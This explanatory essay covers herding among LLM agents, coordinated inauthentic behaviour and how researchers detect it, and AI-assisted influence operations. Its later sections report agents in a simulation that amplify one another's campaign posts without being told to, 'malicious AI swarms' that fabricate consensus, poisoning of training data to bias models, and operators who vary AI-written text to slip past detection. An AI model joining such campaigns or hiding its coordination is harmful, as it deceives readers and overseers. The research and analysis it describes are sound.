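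People do form cascades when the conditions are right. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt drew balls from one of two urns without telling their subjects which one. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were labeled A and the rest B, and the other urn had the reverse. Each subject privately saw one ball, then publicly guessed the urn for money. Later subjects ignored their own ball in most of the rounds where the early guesses made it rational to do so, and sometimes the whole group followed the early guesses to the wrong urn.

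### When everyone gets the same signal

The model assumes that the signals are independent. Suppose instead that the shoppers are agents that run on the same AI model and read the same product page, so they all receive the same signal. They all make the same choice, even if none of them sees another's, and the crowd is right 70% of the time, as often as a single agent.

The table shows how often the majority of 101 shoppers or agents is right.

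| | Earlier choices hidden | Earlier choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | Over 99.9% | 75% |
| One shared signal | 70% | 70% |

Hiding earlier choices therefore works very well against dependence through influence but doesn't help with a common cause. Real agents fall somewhere between the two rows. If they share one signal on half of all questions and have separate signals on the rest, hiding earlier choices raises the crowd's accuracy from 73% to 85%, about half the gain for a crowd of independent shoppers.

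The two kinds of dependence also differ in whether a crowd would reach the same conclusion if it started over. A cascade depends on who happened to choose first, so separate crowds considering the same kettle may reach different conclusions. Crowds that share a signal will all reach the same conclusion. Running several crowds in parallel can therefore reveal influence but not a shared signal.

### Music Lab

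In the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let visitors to a website listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Each visitor belonged to one of nine separate "worlds". In one, nobody could see what others had downloaded. In the other eight, visitors saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, especially in a second version of the experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity.

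In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned from its training data which were popular, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

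For each of 13 models there were 17 worlds:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, which saw no counts
- eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, which saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order
- eight "strong influence" worlds of 720 agents each, which saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top

There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. The agents in each world all ran on the same model and acted once each, one at a time.

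To measure how far a crowd strayed from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations under influence, pᵢ, with its share in the independent world, qᵢ. They used a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure is 0 if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the models, it was about nine times as high as in the original human data under weak influence, and about four times as high under strong influence. These ratios overstate how much further the shares moved, because the measure grows much faster than the shift in shares. With two songs, a move from equal shares to 60:40 scores 0.02 and a move to 79:21 scores 0.18, so roughly tripling the shift multiplies the score by nine.

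The models differed widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, strayed more than eight times as far. Some models were using a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. The others strayed 2.4 times as far as these under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence.

The parallel worlds also diverged, as expected if agents were following one another. In the independent worlds, two random halves of the crowd gave each song nearly the same share. Under social influence, the difference in a song's share between two worlds was more than twice as large for the non-reasoning models as for people. When influence was weak, all 13 models were less predictable than people, but when it was strong, three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people.

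Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted everyone else's. The table gives the average correlations.

| | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity and independent appeal, weak influence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Popularity and independent appeal, strong influence | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| First 30 and later choices, weak influence | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
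| First 30 and later choices, strong influence | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices correlated with later agents' choices at 0.998, while the songs' popularity correlated with their independent appeal at only 0.118. Anyone who controlled the first 30 agents would have decided the chart. But a high correlation with the first 30 isn't always a sign of herding, because agents with the same tastes would make similar choices without seeing them. That probably explains much of GPT-5's correlation of 0.89, since its songs' popularity also correlated with their independent appeal at 0.82. On the correlation between popularity and independent appeal, the reasoning models did no worse than people.

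### Cascades that don't correct themselves

To test whether crowds recover from a bad start, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's choices into an earlier and a later half and checked which half came closer to the independent ranking of the songs. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of the 16 worlds. The rank correlation between their choices and the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero under strong influence.

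This is a real failure for models like Gemma 3 4B, which had a lot to correct. GPT-5 had less room to improve because it had stayed fairly close to its independent ranking. Hashemi and colleagues also note that longer sequences might eventually have corrected themselves.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general index of model intelligence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation fell just short of statistical significance. Today's leading models have surpassed Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring model tested, so they may well herd less on a similar task. But the tested models also differed in size, developer and training, so capability itself may not be the reason. Hashemi and colleagues expect the trend to continue on simple tasks, but they warn that harder tasks,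 conversation between agents and rewards for conformity could each increase herding.

The pattern persisted after two changes to the procedure. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut the average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random raised the divergence slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

### How far the human comparison holds

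Unlike the people in Music Lab, the agents read lyrics instead of listening to recordings, and recommended songs to others instead of downloading them for themselves. Each agent had to pick exactly four songs, while people sampled as many as they liked (just under four on average). In the weak-influence version, the agents saw a list instead of a grid, and the songs were different in all versions. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and Hashemi and colleagues call for a human experiment that matches theirs. Until someone runs it, the comparisons among the models are much more reliable than the ninefold figure.

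People probably herd less than they appear to. Even when the list was in random order, they strongly preferred songs near the top, perhaps because reading 48 titles is tedious, while most of the models showed little such preference. So when the most popular songs were at the top, some of the apparent herding may have been people picking whatever came first, and the true gap in how people and models respond to popularity may be larger than four to one.

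In the independent world, 1,440 agents on one model couldn't see one another's choices, so their recommendations reflect that model's own preferences. Even there, recommendations were far more concentrated than people's downloads. On a scale where 0 means that every song is equally popular and values near 1 mean that one song takes everything, the models averaged 0.45 and people 0.19. The songs and tasks differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the agents seem to have agreed a good deal before any of them saw a count. Even agents that don't influence one another may therefore agree because of a common cause, such as the model they share.

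### Private evidence against other people's choices

Songs have no right answer, so Music Lab can't show whether agents follow others more than they should. Testing this requires giving an agent private evidence of known accuracy, as in the cascade model. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) reports such a test with nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the medical version, the model was told about a patient's symptom, which pointed to the right one of two diagnoses 66.7% of the time. It also saw the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, human or AI, who were each right just as often. A legal version used an accuracy of 55%, and an investment version 70%.

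The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave to each source. A weight of 1 is what Bayes' theorem requires.

| Task | Accuracy of every source | Own evidence | Human advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the medical and investment tasks, the models were too cautious about everything. In the legal task, they trusted others too much and themselves too little. The mistake was small in absolute terms, since a weight of 1.55 amounts to treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as one who is right 58% of the time. When agents choose in sequence, though, the outcome depends on which source carries more weight. With the legal weights, a single earlier choice outweighs an agent's own evidence, so copying could begin with the second agent and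 the whole crowd would be right 55% of the time. With the investment weights, two earlier choices are needed to outweigh an agent's own evidence.

Individual decisions were less clear-cut than these averages. When the evidence was evenly balanced, the models sided with their own evidence in 40% of legal cases, 54% of medical ones and 61% of investment ones. Because each level of accuracy was paired with a different scenario, the legal setting, rather than the weak evidence, might have made the models deferential. The advisers' choices were scripted, so the test measured how agents respond to a crowd but did not let them form one.

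### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If we can measure how an agent responds to a crowd, we should be able to forecast what a population of such agents will do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tried this with a small open model, Mistral 7B. They told an agent that a certain number of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, asked whether it would share the post too, and repeated each question 200 times. They then ran 1,000 agents on a network with four different posts.

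Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many accounts it followed, as well as the fraction of them that had shared it. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts they followed had shared it, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents that followed few accounts. When one of the three accounts an agent followed had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts.

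Agents also got more than one chance. An agent that declined to share a post had to decide again whenever another of its contacts shared it. If f(j, k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares the post on learning that j of them have, the probability that it has shared by the time m of them have is

$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr)$$

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post at each step has a 41% chance of sharing it within five steps. Most of a network may therefore have shared a post that most agents would have declined to share when they first saw it.

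Simulations that used these measured probabilities closely matched the cascades among the real agents, including the point at which a post took off. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that this match was close to guaranteed, because the agents had no memory and no information beyond the prompt. When they instead used an average response that ignored the number of contacts, their forecasts for networks with a few very well-connected agents missed the final share of agents by 17 to 38 percentage points on average. This failure is more instructive, because it suggests that someone who tests an agent alone, or in one large group, may badly misjudge what thousands of copies will do on a real network. These results come from one small model instructed to maximise engagement, and sharing a post is not the same as believing it.

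### Larger groups

Under Condorcet's theorem, a larger group is more likely to be right, but when agents respond to one another, a larger group may only be more likely to agree. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents from a group each pick one of two words, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. They then play others in the group, remembering only their last five rounds. Nobody tells the agents to reach a group-wide consensus, but they nearly always do.

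GPT-4o had almost no preference between "White" and "African" at the start, but groups of three agents settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 did so 72% of the time, groups of 100 did so 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always did. With other words, groups reversed the preference of single agents. A single agent on a Llama model leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The word a group chose could also depend on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents chose "his", though single agents on all four models had started with nearly the same preferences.

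Most of these figures come from simulations that used each model's measured probabilities. Flint and colleagues checked the simulations against games between actual agents. The agents chose between two words, neither of them correct, and earned points for choosing the same one, which product reviewers normally don't. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often large groups are wrong.

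The naming game complicates the idea of detecting influence by running several crowds in parallel. In Music Lab, every choice stayed in the count permanently, so the effects of early luck lasted and the parallel crowds ended up with different results. In the naming game, agents forgot old rounds and kept meeting new partners, so in a large group the effects of early luck faded and a slight bias in the model's responses decided the result every time. Getting the same consensus from ten groups of 1,000 agents would therefore show only that the result didn't depend on chance, and wouldn't confirm the consensus.

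### Moltbook

Experiments like these force agents to look at what others have done. On Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026, agents could decide for themselves whether to look. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, upvotes and topical communities, but only AI agents are supposed to take part. Within weeks it had more than two million registered agents, and researchers who studied them reached conclusions that seem incompatible.

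*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the agents barely influenced one another. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the best scores and the three with the worst, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the popular ones. They weren't, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. After commenting on a post, agents didn't write posts more like it, compared with random posts from the same day. Their posts also didn't drift towards the average of the whole site.

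In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the first month's activity of 148,335 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They grouped the posts in each of the 189 larger communities by meaning and had a language model judge whether each group followed a recognisable pattern. In 130 communities, at least one group did. They interpreted this as agents converging on local norms. They also found agents defending those norms. When posts that minted a crypto token flooded the site, making up 96% of all posts on one day, agents in unrelated communities wrote 886 posts about it, of which 305 were complaints.

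However, a shared pattern is weak evidence of conformity. About 86% of the agents were active in only one community, so it was usually impossible to tell whether an agent changed after joining. An agent whose owner set it up to write poems will fit into a poetry community from its first post. Token-minting posts, which made up 57% of the dataset, follow one format because the protocol requires it.

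Feng and colleagues also concluded that agents respond to upvotes, which directly contradicts Li, Li and Zhou. The most popular agents published about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, but this is only a modest excess, since about half of an agent's posts would follow one picked at random. Agents' posts also resembled their stated personas less after their biggest success, but that resemblance was falling over time anyway. The comparison with shuffled scores deals with this problem, so the finding that upvotes have little or no influence seems better supported.

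A third study, Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), casts doubt on how much of this behaviour came from agents. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so the study treats irregular posting as a sign that an owner stepped in. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably intervening, and the rest were unclear. None of the six phenomena examined that had made headlines, such as agents claiming to be conscious or founding a religion, started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments.

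Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement. An agent might skip a cycle because nothing prompted it to post or because its server was down, and irregular agents were no more likely than regular ones to post promotional or other suspicious content. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents manually, provides some support for the measure. Nearly 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards were irregular posters, as one would expect if irregular posters had the most attentive owners. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that people steered much of the behaviour the public took to be spontaneous.

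Most of these findings can be reconciled. If owners' instructions largely determine what agents write, agents with similar instructions will gather in the same communities and write similar posts, and votes and comments will have little effect on what they write. The complaints about token posts show that some agents, or their owners, reacted to what they read, but they could have done so without adopting anyone else's views. Agents also had little conversation to influence them, since two-thirds of posts received no comments and only 0.5% of comment threads went beyond a first reply.

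The evidence from Moltbook doesn't contradict the Music Lab experiment either, because the tests of influence on Moltbook concern what agents write, and a cascade would show up in how they vote. In a crawl of nearly 100,000 posts that Ning Li cites, upvotes were extremely unequal, scoring 0.979 on the same scale of concentration as before. Agents upvoting whatever was already popular could have produced that inequality, but so could a few owners voting with hundreds of accounts.

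Even if Moltbook's agents hardly ever influenced one another, their opinions wouldn't be independent. When the security company Wiz got into the site's unprotected database, it found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner.

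## Coordination, deception and mere similarity on platforms

If a Moltbook owner told all 88 of their agents to praise the same kettle, readers would see 88 opinions that all came from one person. On a site meant for people, the owner would have to pass the agents off as 88 different shoppers. Platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are.

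Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines inauthentic behaviour in its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy as complex deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups that the same people control. It counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour if it is particularly sophisticated, if "false identities are central to the operation", and if the operators try to avoid detection or appear authentic. The content of the posts is irrelevant, so a network of fake shoppers recommending a kettle breaks the rule even if the kettle is good.

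Meta has rewritten the policy several times. One earlier version covered only operators who mainly wanted to manipulate public debate. Earlier versions also banned misleading people about how popular something is. The current text contains neither clause, though other Meta rules may cover fake popularity.

### Common direction and concealment

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour combines common direction and concealment, which can also occur separately. Common direction means one person or organisation decides what the accounts promote. Concealment means the accounts mislead others about who is behind them.

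| | Concealment | No concealment |
|---|---|---|
| **Common direction** | A company runs 200 invented shoppers who praise its kettle | A consumer group asks members to post the same complaint under their own names |
| **No common direction** | Rival sellers each write one fake review of their own kettle | Thousands of buyers each ask the same AI assistant to write their review |

Only the invented shoppers meet Meta's definition. Open coordination can also do harm, and Facebook found in 2021 that its rules didn't cover it. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reported that the company added a separate rule for groups that coordinate without being inauthentic. Facebook used the rule the same day to shut down much of a German network promoting the Querdenken conspiracy theory, which had fuelled resistance to Covid restrictions.

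Buyers who use the same AI assistant to write their reviews of a kettle have done nothing wrong. Each of them owns the kettle, posts under their own name and acts without direction from anyone. Their reviews may still be similar in wording, structure and choice of points, because the same model wrote them all.

How much this weakens the reviews as evidence depends on what each buyer contributed. If a thousand buyers each told the assistant how their own kettle had performed, the reviews contain nearly a thousand separate reports, even if they sound alike. If the buyers typed only "write a review of this kettle" and posted the result, the reviews all contain the model's opinion rather than the buyers' experience.

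Common direction reduces the number of separate judgements whether or not anyone hides it, but concealment stops readers from noticing. A reader who sees a thousand signed copies of a complaint under a consumer group's logo knows that one office wrote it, and can still take the signatures as a sign that a thousand people agree. Reviews written with the same AI assistant can mislead readers even when nobody conceals anything, because a review normally doesn't state which model helped to write it. Removing every fake account from a platform would not fix this problem in its ratings.

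### How researchers look for coordination

Researchers outside the platforms can rarely see who controls an account, so they check whether accounts behave more alike than independent accounts would. Similarity alone doesn't show common control, because two strangers who post about the same election all day will share many popular hashtags.

In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) compare real accounts with a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows how much similarity to expect by chance.

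1. Record which posts each account retweeted and which hashtags and links it used in its own posts, leaving out accounts and items with too little activity to compare.
2. For retweets, hashtags and links separately, build a network that connects each account to the items it shared and counts how often it shared them.
3. Give rare items more weight, then calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, from 0 to 1.
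4. Reshuffle the items among the accounts, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same.
5. Work out how often a reshuffled pair is at least as similar as the real pair. This is the pair's p-value, and a small one means that chance rarely produces so much similarity.
6. Pool the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then pool the results for all of an account's partners, and rank the accounts by suspicion.

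The weighting reflects the fact that sharing an obscure link is more telling than sharing a famous one. If N is the number of accounts and nⱼ is the number that used item j, then

$$\text{weight}_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

Among 1,000 accounts, a hashtag that 500 of them used has a weight of 1.1, and one that only 10 used has a weight of 4.6. Suppose two accounts each use one common and one rare hashtag, once each. If they have only the rare one in common, their similarity is 0.95. If they have only the common one in common, it is 0.05. Without the weights, it would be 0.5 in both cases. (The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two accounts' lists of weighted counts.)

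Reshuffling matters because very active accounts look alike by chance. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts, one more active than the other, each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of random pairs with the less active pair's activity levels were that similar, compared with more than 90% of random pairs with the more active pair's levels. A fixed similarity cut-off would have treated both pairs the same. A full reshuffle for every calculation would take too long, so Silva and colleagues approximate it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels.

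Pooling p-values lets weak signs of coordination add up. If a pair of accounts has a p-value of 0.1 for retweets, for hashtags and for links, none of the three is remarkable, but their product is 0.001. Reading that product as a probability would repeat Roy Meadow's mistake in the Sally Clark trial of treating related events as independent, because a person who retweets a campaign's posts is also likely to use its hashtags. Silva and colleagues use the product only to rank accounts. They also tried keeping only the smallest p-value, and scoring accounts by their number of suspicious partners or their centrality in the resulting network, which made eight variants in all.

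### How well the method works

The test data came from nine operations on Twitter that the platform had attributed to state actors. For comparison, each dataset also included ordinary accounts that had posted about related topics on the same dates. The datasets contained about 19 million posts from some 152,000 accounts.

Silva and colleagues measured success mainly by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The best variant, which multiplied p-values at both stages of pooling, had a mean AUC of about 0.75.

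The results behind that average varied widely by operation. The same variant scored almost 1 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but only 0.34 on "Iran 6", where it ranked the ordinary account as more suspicious about two times in three. Six of the eight variants scored below 0.5 on Iran 6, and the other two scored barely above it.

The scores also leave out accounts that shared too little to compare, so the method can't assess an operation that spreads its work over many quiet accounts. Only about half of the operations' accounts and 3.5% of the ordinary accounts were active enough to be included.

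An AUC of 0.75 is too low to identify individual accounts reliably. If the suspicion scores of directed and ordinary accounts follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary accounts catches about 37% of directed ones. On a platform where one account in a hundred is directed, that threshold would flag about 27 ordinary accounts for every directed one. The method is more useful for finding groups to examine more closely.

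### Two errors that shared models make likely

The null model assumes that each account draws its items at random from everything in circulation. Real accounts don't choose at random, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores topics and communities, so overlap may come from shared interests. Unconnected accounts can also overlap because they use the same AI assistant.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 reviewers use an assistant that tends to add the same unusual hashtag. These reviewers would look suspiciously alike, and giving rare items more weight would make them look even more so. The hashtag would have a weight of 3.5, more than three times that of one used by half the reviewers. Honest users of the same assistant may therefore look coordinated.

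This is an inference. The test had no group of accounts known to share an assistant, and its three indicators don't measure wording, so similar prose alone wouldn't trigger it. But Silva and colleagues note that the method could also use keywords and topics, and other researchers already look for similar language. The Iran 6 result does show the more general problem that ordinary accounts can look more coordinated than an operation's accounts.

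The opposite error is to mistake directed accounts for independent ones. Operators try to make the accounts they control look unrelated, and language models have made it easy to vary the text. It is less clear how often this works. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) maintains that behavioural detection remains effective against operations that use AI, because the company found the latest networks through behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts. That is good evidence that varied text alone doesn't hide a network. But the report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it can't establish how many Meta missed.

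A detector that relies on text makes both errors more often. It can flag unrelated, honest users whose posts are similar because they use the same assistant, and it can miss accounts that one operator runs for a single purpose but whose posts differ. Evidence about who controls the accounts would separate the two groups much better, but platforms hold most of it.

### Agents that coordinate without a plan

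An operator may not need to tell agents how to cooperate. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 were the audience, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles taken from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election.

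Orlando and colleagues tested the ten campaign agents under three conditions, running each condition three times for 50 rounds. In the first, the agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third and most organised, the agents reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan.

| | Goal only | Teammates known | Shared plan | Audience agents |
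|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that went to the campaign's own agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of posts within the group | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in the posts that agents re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares per campaign post by the audience | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

The agents supported one another about as much when they knew their teammates' names as when they shared a plan. No human told them to re-share each other's posts, and some wrote in their logs that they did so to help a teammate's message spread. However, people set the campaign's goal and supplied the list of names, so the agents developed only the tactics themselves.

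The goal-only condition matters most for judging consensus. Agents in that condition didn't know they had teammates, yet 82% of their re-shares went to one another, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. Their posts were also almost as similar as those of agents with a shared plan. A reader who measured text similarity could hardly have distinguished agents that conferred from agents that had only received the same instruction. Whether the agents conferred makes no difference to the value of their agreement as evidence about the candidate, because in all three conditions the ten agents expressed one operator's view.

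The gap between 0.89 and the audience's 0.62 is harder to interpret. The campaign agents were all promoting one candidate, while the audience agents had different views and interests, so much of the gap may come from subject matter rather than coordination. If thousands of buyers asked one assistant to review the same kettle, their reviews would also share a subject, so they might look more like the campaign's posts than the audience's.

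The audience was also made up of language models, so its response is weak evidence of how people would respond. Even among these models, better coordination increased re-shares but not comments or the diversity of the audience.

### Fabricated consensus

Twenty-two researchers warn of a more ambitious version of such a campaign in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

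Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm could plant the same idea in communities that normally disagree, and like its own posts, so that the idea seemed to have support on all sides. Because people change their opinions partly according to what their peers seem to think, they would give this support more weight than it deserves. They might also repeat the idea themselves, which would make the false consensus partly real. Schroeder and colleagues add that this would erode the independence that the wisdom of crowds depends on.

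The argument is sound, but it does not show that swarms will succeed on this scale. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. The cases they document are deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and none of these required a swarm.

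A later paper with the same lead author is explicit about the gap. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe four levels of automation:

- People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
- People direct a set of invented personas, each with its own identity.
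- Agents adapt their messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
- Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves.

They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and judgement. Meta's report likewise says that threat actors haven't yet deployed autonomous agents at scale.

An operation could also create false agreement without running any accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects training text for language models. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on such text can make a model more favourable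 to China's leaders and institutions.

If this works on a popular assistant, honest users who ask it for help could spread an operator's view without knowing it. Their accounts would be real, so a search for false identities would find nothing. The copied websites and the experiments with training text are documented, but a resulting false consensus among an assistant's users is still an inference.

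### Operations documented in 2026

Platforms and AI companies have described several recent operations in some detail, most of them at the two lower levels of automation. Meta identified some use of generative AI by every coordinated inauthentic network in its report, even if only to make profile pictures.

A commercial operation based in Israel came closest to fabricating consensus. Meta, which believes the operation worked for several clients, removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists, while clusters of automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under their posts. The network ran anti-government content in Iran and Angola, partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and anti-immigrant campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. Residents of each country could have mistaken the comments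 for local agreement.

In another operation, ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, worked with a public relations firm to fabricate an aggregate opinion directly, using an invented research institute in Moldova as a front. The campaign ran surveys with leading questions and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. Real people may have answered the surveys, in which case checking for fake respondents wouldn't have exposed the problem.

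OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, operators posing as Americans used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In the other, they produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. The electricity comments joined a real debate and linked to genuine news stories. Many Americans do worry about their bills, so such fake comments exaggerate an existing opinion.

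In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community that published an index of national sovereignty favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The operators therefore faked agreement among experts as well as ordinary users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

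### How much difference the campaigns made

Most of these campaigns seem to have reached few people. OpenAI gave the two Chinese campaigns the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale, which grades operations by how far they spread, and found that most of their posts got little or no visible engagement. Posts promoting the Burke Institute typically got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta reports that it usually blocks ads from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them.

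AI-written text doesn't seem to change this by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concluded that the popularity of the accounts posting the material probably mattered more to engagement than the use of AI.

The best evidence on whether influence operations change opinions predates generative AI. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite a study of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the agency also wanted to spread doubt and distrust, and that cost and speed limited human operators in ways that AI can ease.

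Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, examined 4,116 retweet chains from the 2019 British election. They compared the number of ordinary accounts that coordinated accounts reached directly with the most that an equal number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain. In the larger chains, the coordinated accounts achieved about 10% of that maximum. However, the researchers identified these accounts by their similar behaviour, so some may have been honest activists.

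Di Marco and colleagues simulated how far a message would travel from accounts in operations that Twitter had attributed to states, if each account had a 30% chance of passing it to each neighbour. Accounts in most of the Iranian operations, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, spread the message about as far as the same number of well-connected accounts, or further. Those in Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally spread it less far. The simulation measured how well placed the accounts were to spread a message, and neither analysis measured whether anyone changed their mind.

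The published cases come from companies that found and stopped the operations, sometimes early. Undetected campaigns may have been more effective. Still, the evidence falls well short of showing that coordinated accounts have already shifted public opinion on a large scale.

A campaign that persuades nobody can still distort measures of public opinion, because a count includes posts that nobody reads. If a kettle has 100 honest ratings averaging 3.5 stars, 50 fake five-star ratings raise its average to 4.0 even if no shopper opens a single review. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and policymakers who estimate public opinion by counting social media posts may mistake a synthetic consensus for a country's opinion.

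## Whether readers discount repeated opinions

A shopper who knew that one person left 50 of a kettle's 150 ratings could count those 50 as one. Correlated opinions mislead only readers who don't make this kind of adjustment. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating repeated or related reports as independent.

Suppose four reviewers estimate how long a kettle will last. Three copy a figure of five years from the same magazine, and the fourth makes a separate estimate of three years that is as reliable as the magazine's. A naive reader averages all four figures and gets 4.5 years, while a reader who counts each source once averages five and three and gets 4.

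The naive reader will also be overconfident. Averaging four independent estimates would halve the typical error of a single one, but the naive average gives the magazine three-quarters of the weight, so its typical error is only about a fifth smaller than a single estimate's.

### Reports that partly overlap

Few real reports are exact copies, so *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested people on reports that shared only part of their content. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate.

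In one round the true number was 10, and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants saw the 12 directly. Three intermediaries each averaged the 12 with one of the other estimates, so they reported 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants knew the procedure and could reverse it. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. The correct answer from this information was 7.75, the average of the four original estimates. Averaging the 12 and the three reports gives 9.88, which happened to be closer to the true number in this round. But participants who saw overlapping reports earned less on average than a comparison group who saw the original estimates (€10.25 against €12.92).

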